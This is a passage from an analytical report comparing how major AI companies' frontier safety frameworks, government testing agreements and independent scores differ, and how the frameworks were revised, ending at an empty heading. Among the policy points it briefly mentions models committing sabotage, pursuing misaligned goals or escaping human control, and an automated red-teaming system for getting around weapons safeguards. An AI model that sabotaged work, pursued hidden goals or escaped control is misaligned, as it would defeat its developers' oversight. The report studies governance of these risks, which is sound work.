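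One possible reason is that breaking the promise was more embarrassing for American companies. The pledge had no penalty, so its force depended on journalists, legislators, employees and customers noticing. A company in San Francisco probably faced more of that scrutiny than one in Beijing. This is only a guess, because the missing companies also tended to be smaller and further from the frontier, and the Chinese ones answered to a government with its own AI rules. Regulation alone doesn't easily explain the pattern either, since Mistral was based in the EU, where binding law was closest to taking effect.

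Among the six companies compared here, the deadline most influenced those that already had a reputation to protect. The deadline explains why Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025 instead of later, but not why they cared about keeping an unenforceable promise.

### Agreements to let the government test models

If the order of publication reflects a lasting difference between the companies, the same order should appear in their other voluntary commitments. The dates when each company agreed to let the US government test its models before release offer a useful comparison. Such an agreement arguably requires more of a company than a framework does, because the company has to hand over an unreleased product to outsiders.

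Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The agreements gave the institute, part of NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

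Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, more than twenty months later, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. The Commerce Department later took down a page about the May agreements without explanation, but The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that this didn't necessarily mean the program had ended.

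On 24 June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without a government review agreement, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which drew on New York Times reporting. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026). On 4 August, Meta attended a White House meeting about a new voluntary review process. The companies there agreed to the process, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

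| Company | First framework | Agreement on US government testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | August 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | May 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | None by 24 June 2026; accepted a wider review process in August 2026 |

The companies signed testing agreements in mostly the same order as they published their frameworks. If we treat the three frameworks from February 2025 as a tie, no company signed before one that had published earlier. If the order of signing were random, there would be a one in fifteen chance that Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two to sign.

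But the second series depends partly on the first, because a company that has already written down which dangerous abilities it tests for has less work to do before letting the government test for them too. The government also had a say in whom it signed with. A new institute with limited staff may have started with two startups that were eager to cooperate.

The most informative difference is in Google DeepMind's position. It published its framework third, before Meta and Microsoft, but signed a testing agreement at the same time as Microsoft and xAI. If its researchers' concern about catastrophe determined when it took these steps, we would expect it to have signed much closer to when Anthropic and OpenAI did. One explanation is that the laboratory could publish a framework fairly easily but needed more support from Alphabet to give a government access to unreleased Google products. That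 would fit the split between the laboratory and its parent company, but these dates alone can't confirm it.

Meta's old business model no longer explains its delay. Meta released Muse Spark, a model with private weights, in April 2026, and by June it was selling the same kind of closed system as the companies that had signed.

Companies signed both rounds of agreements under the threat of regulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) pointed out that the 2024 agreements came during a push for laws on catastrophic risk, including the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. The 2026 agreements came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

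Regulatory exposure therefore explains fairly well when companies signed. It explains less well which companies signed in 2024, because the California bill also threatened Google and Meta, and neither signed.

By the summer of 2026, agreeing to a government review had also become less clearly voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit models for up to 30 days of review without requiring a licence, but officials were emailing Meta to press it to take part. Also in June, Anthropic switched off its two strongest models worldwide after the government told it to keep foreigners from using them, The Next Web reported. Other companies might reasonably have concluded that refusing a review was risky. Meta's agreement in August is therefore much weaker evidence of a company's own preferences than Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements two years earlier.

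It is also hard to know what Meta agreed to. The White House planned to share the details of the review process only with selected companies, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reported that the process appeared to exclude open-weight models.

### Other ways to get the same order

Imitation could explain much of this sequence. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and its evaluation team had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing their models. Those two companies might have published first because they were closest to METR. But they might have been close to METR because they were worried about catastrophe, in which case the connection is one way that mission belief led them to publish early.

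Imitation also makes it harder to attribute the later frameworks to the deadline alone. By the time of the Seoul summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had shown governments what a framework could look like, and the pledge called for something similar from other companies. The beliefs of people at Anthropic may therefore have strongly influenced Meta's framework, even if nobody at Meta shared them.

The shorter gaps between publication dates are hard to interpret because we mostly don't know when companies started writing. A startup with a few hundred employees can approve a policy faster than Google can, so Google DeepMind could have started at about the same time as OpenAI and still finished months later. Anthropic and OpenAI published only about three months apart. That gap is too short to establish whether market leaders or challengers have more reason to show restraint, which is where the two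 versions of the competitive position explanation disagree.

The gap of more than sixteen months between Anthropic and Meta is much harder to attribute to paperwork. Both companies had made the White House commitments and answered the British request. Meta had far more lawyers and policy staff, so it could have published a framework in 2023 if it had wanted one.

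## Independent scores of the frameworks and of compliance

A company can publish a framework early and still promise very little. Several outside groups have scored the frameworks' texts, and others have scored what the companies did. All of them ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above Meta, and those that scored xAI ranked it below Anthropic and OpenAI too. They agree much less about Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

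### SaferAI's scores of the texts

The most detailed scoring is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They ignored everything else the companies had published, including research papers and model cards (which report a model's abilities and test results), so a company gets no credit for even an excellent test if it didn't promise that test in its framework.

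The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company tracks, how it looks for new ones, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, which thresholds trigger safeguards, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards on use, and continued testing of both the model and its safeguards.
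- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

For each criterion, the scorers gave one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company got 10 percent for barely acknowledging a subject and 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps. Promises worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 marks for consistency. The scorers published the quotations and reasoning behind each mark, so a company can show where it thinks they misread its policy.

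| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

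These scores look very low partly because SaferAI took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A more realistic target is the "peer ceiling", which combines the best mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion, using the same weights. The peer ceiling is 54 percent, so a company could reach that score just by copying the best parts of other companies' frameworks.

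The ceiling may still be slightly too high, because a company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model soon can more easily promise elaborate precautions. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers leaders in capability, a group that excludes Microsoft.

The overall scores form two groups. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart, and a twelve-point gap separates them from the other four companies, which are within five points of one another.

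### How the order changes by dimension

Anthropic leads on risk treatment and governance, and OpenAI leads on the other two dimensions. If the governance scores were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about three points, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie.

SaferAI gave companies higher governance scores for describing particular jobs and committees. It gave Anthropic 75 percent for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves decisions to train and release models, and 90 percent for letting staff report violations anonymously and protecting them from retaliation. OpenAI earned 90 percent each for an advisory group that reviews test results and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. Microsoft came third of the six because it assigns responsibility for risks to designated senior executives and audits its framework internally.

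Google DeepMind came last on governance, scoring 10 percent or less on 14 of the 20 criteria. Its framework says very little about what auditors or board committees would do about a dangerous model, and it refers to "appropriate" governance bodies without naming them. The low scores reflect these omissions and don't show that Google lacks such bodies.

xAI's results show how misleading a score based only on text can be. It earned 50 percent for leadership's commitment to safety, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". With that and its promises to protect whistleblowers, xAI scored 58 percent on risk culture, compared with Google DeepMind's 12 percent. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

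xAI's mark for pausing is also too high. SaferAI gave it 50 percent on the criterion about halting development, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. METR found no such condition in xAI's framework. That seems the better reading, since shutting down a running system is different from stopping work on the next one.

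### One criterion worked through

One criterion helps explain Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind. SaferAI checked whether each company states, for every area it tracks, the most risk it is willing to accept. A company can meet this criterion by describing an unacceptable scenario, without giving numbers.

Meta scored 75 percent. For each area, it lists the "catastrophic outcomes" it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud and scams. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. It says its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define severe harm, and it explicitly sets no acceptable level of risk for misalignment.

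The criterion is worth about 2.3 percent of the total score, so it added about 1.75 points to Meta's total and 0.2 to Google DeepMind's. This difference of 1.5 points is larger than the gap between their overall scores, so Google DeepMind would have finished ahead of Meta if it had written a similar list of outcomes.

Meta's mark is also fairly generous, because a list of disasters to prevent doesn't specify how high a probability of each the company would accept. SaferAI has a separate criterion for attaching probabilities to the scenarios, and Meta earned only 10 percent on it.

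The total also barely reflects how firmly a company has promised to halt development, because that criterion counts for only 3.25 percent of it. Anthropic earned half marks on the criterion, so deleting the promise would have lowered its total by only about 1.6 points. The criterion's own score is a better measure for readers who care mostly about pause commitments. Microsoft scored 25 percent on it and Google DeepMind 10 percent, well below the other four companies.

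SaferAI may be biased in two ways. It took its criteria from a risk management proposal that several of its own researchers helped write, so it was partly grading companies on how well they followed its own advice. It also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third of the twelve. G42's place doesn't affect the order of the six companies here, but its marks helped raise the peer ceiling.

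The scores are also somewhat out of date. SaferAI read version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, which came before the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It used OpenAI's framework from April 2025, xAI's from August 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and cited Meta's original publication from February 2025.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies using expert judgment instead of a fixed formula. Safety frameworks are one of six areas in its Summer 2026 index, which also covers testing, current harms and openness, among others. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven reviewers, who graded companies in the areas they knew best. The reviewers decided how much each piece of evidence mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

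Anthropic received a B- on frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute did not grade Microsoft because it mainly covers companies that have released the most capable models.

The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They liked how Google DeepMind matched its security measures to levels of danger. They praised Meta's analysis of how disasters could happen but objected that it disclosed no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. They considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company hadn't said who would act on them.

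The index's reviewers also judged OpenAI's advisory group differently from SaferAI. The group earned OpenAI 90 percent from SaferAI, but the index lists it as a weakness because OpenAI's leaders can overrule it. Both assessments are reasonable, since SaferAI was checking whether the group existed and had a defined role, while the reviewers cared more about whether it could stop anyone.

The next table compares the index's last three editions. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3 and cover all six areas. The earliest scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

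| Company | Overall, Summer 2025 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |

No company's framework grade moved by more than one step between the two most recent editions. Changes that small could be due to turnover among the reviewers. Two of the eight people on the Future of Life Institute's winter panel had left by the summer, and one new person had joined.

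Anthropic's grade improved even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The most likely explanation is that the panel also had a second Anthropic document, a compliance framework whose definition of large-scale harm closely follows California's law. The higher grade may therefore partly reflect legal compliance.

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, and some of its reviewers are also campaigners. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of the three top-ranked companies signed. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These reviewers might favor companies that share their worries, although they criticized Anthropic harshly.

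The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026 after skipping the previous round, while xAI answered only the previous round. This credit affects the overall scores more than the framework grades, but it probably explains a little of Meta's rise and xAI's fall.

For three companies, the panel read newer texts than SaferAI did, all from April 2026: Anthropic's version 3.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and a new Meta framework. For OpenAI and xAI, it read the same versions as SaferAI, from April 2025 and August 2025 respectively.

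### Why the scorers disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

The mission belief explanation predicts that Google DeepMind's long concern about catastrophe would produce a stricter framework than Meta's. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind higher.

SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit promises in the framework, where Meta is more specific about threats and about monitoring models after release. Other scorers also count research and model cards, which helps Google DeepMind. One of these, AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 21 percent and Meta 5 percent in July 2025. Nearly half of that gap came from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29 percent and Meta 1 percent. Google DeepMind also scored twice as high as Meta for supporting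 safety research.

The broader evidence explains the Future of Life Institute's overall scores well, but its framework grades less well. For those grades, reviewers were supposed to assess the published frameworks, using SaferAI's four dimensions and some of SaferAI's evidence. Their knowledge of the companies' other work may have influenced them. They also had newer versions of the frameworks and no fixed weights, so they could give Google DeepMind's security plans more weight, and Meta's list of disasters less, than SaferAI did.

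The two companies score about equally when only the texts of their frameworks are compared. Google DeepMind does considerably better when the scorers also count testing and research. Its researchers' concern about catastrophe seems to show up more in their work than in the company's promises.

### Whether companies kept an earlier set of promises

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments concerns the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all sixteen companies that made them.

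The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

| Company | Score | Indicators met, out of 30 |
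|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 25 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 24 |
| Google | 76.7% | 23 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 22 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 |

xAI has no score because it never made the commitments. Each of the top four companies is just one indicator ahead of the next, and the researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their marks. The order of those four therefore means very little. Meta's position is only slightly more secure, since it is two indicators behind Microsoft.

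Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they got for their 2024 testing agreements. They were also the only two companies whose testing covered every danger named in the commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for protecting model weights, while Meta met none.

Wang and colleagues scored leniently where the commitments were vague. Anthropic got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, although Claude didn't generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they gave companies credit for constructive steps even when the companies' other conduct conflicted with the commitment.

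The study's main bias is toward companies that publish a lot. The researchers used no leaks, journalism or outside tests, and they gave no point when they found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score badly because it kept the details secret. The study therefore measures whether companies showed publicly that they had kept their promises, and only partly measures whether they kept them.

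### Lapses and models held back

No comparable score measures whether companies follow their safety frameworks, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The clearest lapse is xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats this as a broken promise, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack abilities in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published a month later, omitted them.

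xAI does have a technical defense, since its draft covered only future models and Grok 4 may already have been under way when xAI wrote it. But a company that takes its own policy seriously would probably not rely on that exception for its most capable model, particularly after missing its deadline for the final version.

Counting lapses unfairly favors companies that promise less, because they have fewer promises to break. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, doesn't commit the company to publishing evaluation results. If it released a model without a safety report, it might deserve the same criticism as xAI without having violated its framework. Anthropic's framework contains more specific duties, so critics have more to check.

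Holding back a model is better evidence of a company's restraint, since delay can cost it money. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

This shows that safety standards can delay an important OpenAI product, but it is less clear that the Preparedness Framework caused the delay. Although the framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities, not alignment, it calls for safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the "High" level, so it could have required the delay. OpenAI could instead have delayed the product under separate release standards, or because an unreliable model would have annoyed customers.

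Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. It isn't clear that the company's voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, led to these decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks at the time. Anthropic covered them in its separate compliance framework.

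Both companies gave up some sales, at least temporarily, which counts in their favor. Neither case shows that a framework made a company do something its leaders would otherwise have refused. Evidence of that would probably have to come from internal records or an outside audit. Anthropic has promised outside reviews about once a year, but SaferAI notes that these check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

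### Which rankings hold up

The four scorings below measure different things, so their numbers are not comparable across columns. The order within each column is what matters.

| Company | SaferAI, framework text | Future of Life Institute, frameworks, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, safety practices, July 2025 | Wang and colleagues, White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 27% | 80.0% |
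| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 17% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 21% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 5% | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | 18% | No grade | 3% | 73.3% |
| xAI | 16% | D | 3% | Not a signatory |

For ten of the 15 possible pairs of companies, every scorer that covered both put the same one ahead. Anthropic always scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI always scored higher than Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Google DeepMind always scored higher than Microsoft and xAI, though its lead over Microsoft was tiny in two of the three scorings that included both.

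The scorers disagreed about four pairs: Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and Microsoft. The remaining pair, Microsoft and xAI, tied in one scoring and were two points apart in another.

Meta's lead over xAI in the table is recent. xAI had the higher overall score in both 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, and the two companies' framework grades were equal in the winter edition.

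This agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent scorings would be, because the institute used SaferAI's evidence to grade frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another part of its index. An error or blind spot in one scoring could easily have affected another.

A comparison of strictness can most safely treat Anthropic and OpenAI as the top group, without ranking one above the other, and put xAI at or near the bottom. Microsoft is the hardest to place. It ranked fourth of the five companies scored on the White House commitments and fifth of six on its framework, but AI Lab Watch gave it only 3 percent, and the Future of Life Institute didn't grade it.

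## Revisions as competition and law changed

It is easier to isolate a cause by comparing two versions of one company's framework than by comparing different companies, because a company's founding and culture stay roughly the same. Anthropic's founders worried about catastrophe in both 2023 and 2026, so that worry alone can't explain why they dropped a promise in between. Something else must have changed, such as their rivals, the law, their models, or their view of what a promise could achieve.

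Five of the companies have published revisions worth comparing. The exception is Microsoft, which has no well-documented rewrite of its February 2025 framework.

| Date | Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Broadens its competitor clause; adds a threshold for AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Says its safeguards may depend on what other developers do |
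| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Adds a competitor clause; drops persuasion; says more about misalignment |
| August 2025 | xAI final version | Drops thresholds for cyberattack abilities; changes "would" to "may" |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Allows comparison with rivals' risk; stops naming review bodies; adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
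| April 2026 | Meta 2 | Adds loss of control |
| April–July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Gives its trust more power; redefines two thresholds; limits who sees unredacted reports |

### How rivals entered the frameworks

OpenAI has the best-known competitor clause. Since April 2025 it has said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed the change to growing competitive pressure. Under the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

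These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also easy to satisfy in the situation the clause covers, because once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. If every company reasons this way, one careless release can lead them all to lower their standards.

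Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar clauses before OpenAI did. Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the nonprofit GovAI, says the company broadened this considerably in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it promised in that case to press the US government to act. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By April 2025, all three companies that had published frameworks before the Seoul summit had some version of the clause.

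OpenAI added its clause while it was losing the lead it had held in 2023, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind added theirs while they were catching up. Whether a company is gaining or losing ground in the market therefore doesn't predict this kind of loosening very well. All three faced a more crowded field, in which any of them could expect to lose customers by waiting.

### Other promises that companies dropped in 2025

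OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. Its "Critical" level covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, which no longer include persuasion.

OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which required thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society would have to deal with many aspects of AI persuasion, but didn't think this excused the developer. He seems right at least about the old Critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could plausibly cause harm on that scale.

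The same revision improved other parts of the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasized stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, mostly because it dealt with misaligned models used inside the company. But it said the text still wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI hadn't said how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

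Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is also mixed. It lets the company judge a model's risk partly by comparison with rivals' models, and it no longer names the internal councils that would approve the company's response when a model reached a threshold. But it added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The European Union's Code of Practice, which Google had signed, had listed manipulation as a risk that summer, so Google may have added it more because of the law than because of its own worries.

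xAI's changes are harder to defend. In its draft, the company said that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the final version it said that it "may". It also removed the cyberattack thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level's safeguards, or pause if it couldn't. It defined the levels for existing and near-term models in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined.

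Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each danger, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its rivals do not.

| Danger | What Anthropic promises on its own | What it recommends for the whole industry |
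|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Apply those safeguards to more uses; send policymakers proposals for detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much tighter security |
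| Sabotage by a model | Describe its models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

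Some of the recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. The most important is security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which the old policy required at higher capability levels. Williams and Freund emphasize that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, so the change affects only what it had promised to do later.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the old policy required Anthropic to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks bad, but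 Anthropic wasn't avoiding the analysis altogether, since it had published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage on 10 February.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger others already pose, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the report.

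The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic has met at least one of the harder goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined, and Anthropic itself judged whether it did.

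Anthropic also kept a partial promise to pause in an appendix. It will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. It makes no such promise for a close race with careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous case.

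### The reasons for the change and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

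In its announcement, Anthropic also described what it had learned from two and a half years with the policy. It had expected that it would be clear when a model reached a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies ended, stronger models were available.

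Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the higher safeguards. For example, the research organization RAND had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

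Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that it had reached a high threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Without those consequences, they argue, the company can be more candid about its models.

Their objections are also fairly strong. A pause by a leading company would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Describing the risk as unacceptable in a report that justifies a release won't attract the same attention. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. And they argue that if the real problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

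Some critics felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe that the pause commitment was firm. Williams and Freund are less upset than others, since the competitor clause had always made the commitment conditional and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, Anthropic let a flattering misreading stand for two years, so it can't complain much if people doubt its next promise.

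On balance, Williams and Freund came to view the new version more favorably than they had at first. They compare three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it but use the competitor clause to avoid following it, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last, which they consider more honest than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow.

This comparison leaves out shorter or narrower pauses. A company could promise to wait two months whenever it reaches a major threshold, which would put it at some disadvantage but leave it able to compete. The collective-action argument is also weaker for a leader than for a company in third place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that being ahead gives the company more power to pull others toward good practices but "also accelerates the field" (Amodei,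 2026). If so, a pause by the leader would slow the field to some extent.

### Revisions that went the other way

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. The company's AI leadership and approach to releasing models had changed since it published the first version. Alexandr Wang, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of superintelligent AI with the director of the Center for AI Safety, had taken charge of its AI work in 2025. Yann LeCun, who dismissed such dangers, had left. Meta was also starting to keep the weights of its best models private, so a rule that blocks the release of weights no longer threatened its whole strategy.

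Meta's revision is weaker evidence that leadership or business strategy matters than all of this suggests, because California's SB 53 had taken effect three months earlier. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping human control, so Meta had to address that danger whoever was in charge. We can therefore infer little from the revision about whether anyone at Meta had changed their mind.

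Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from the same month, was a smaller step toward strictness. Anthropic's revisions since February have been more mixed. In its own version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it says had always been true. Version 3.2 made the policy somewhat stricter by giving the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

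In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group make a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It now covers models that can take the place of one of the world's few leading specialists, for weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse. A model therefore has to be more capable to reach the threshold, but the potential disaster can be smaller.

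Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, loosened one commitment. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. These are reasonable concerns, but fewer people can now notice if the public version omits something important. The same version also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report.

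### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

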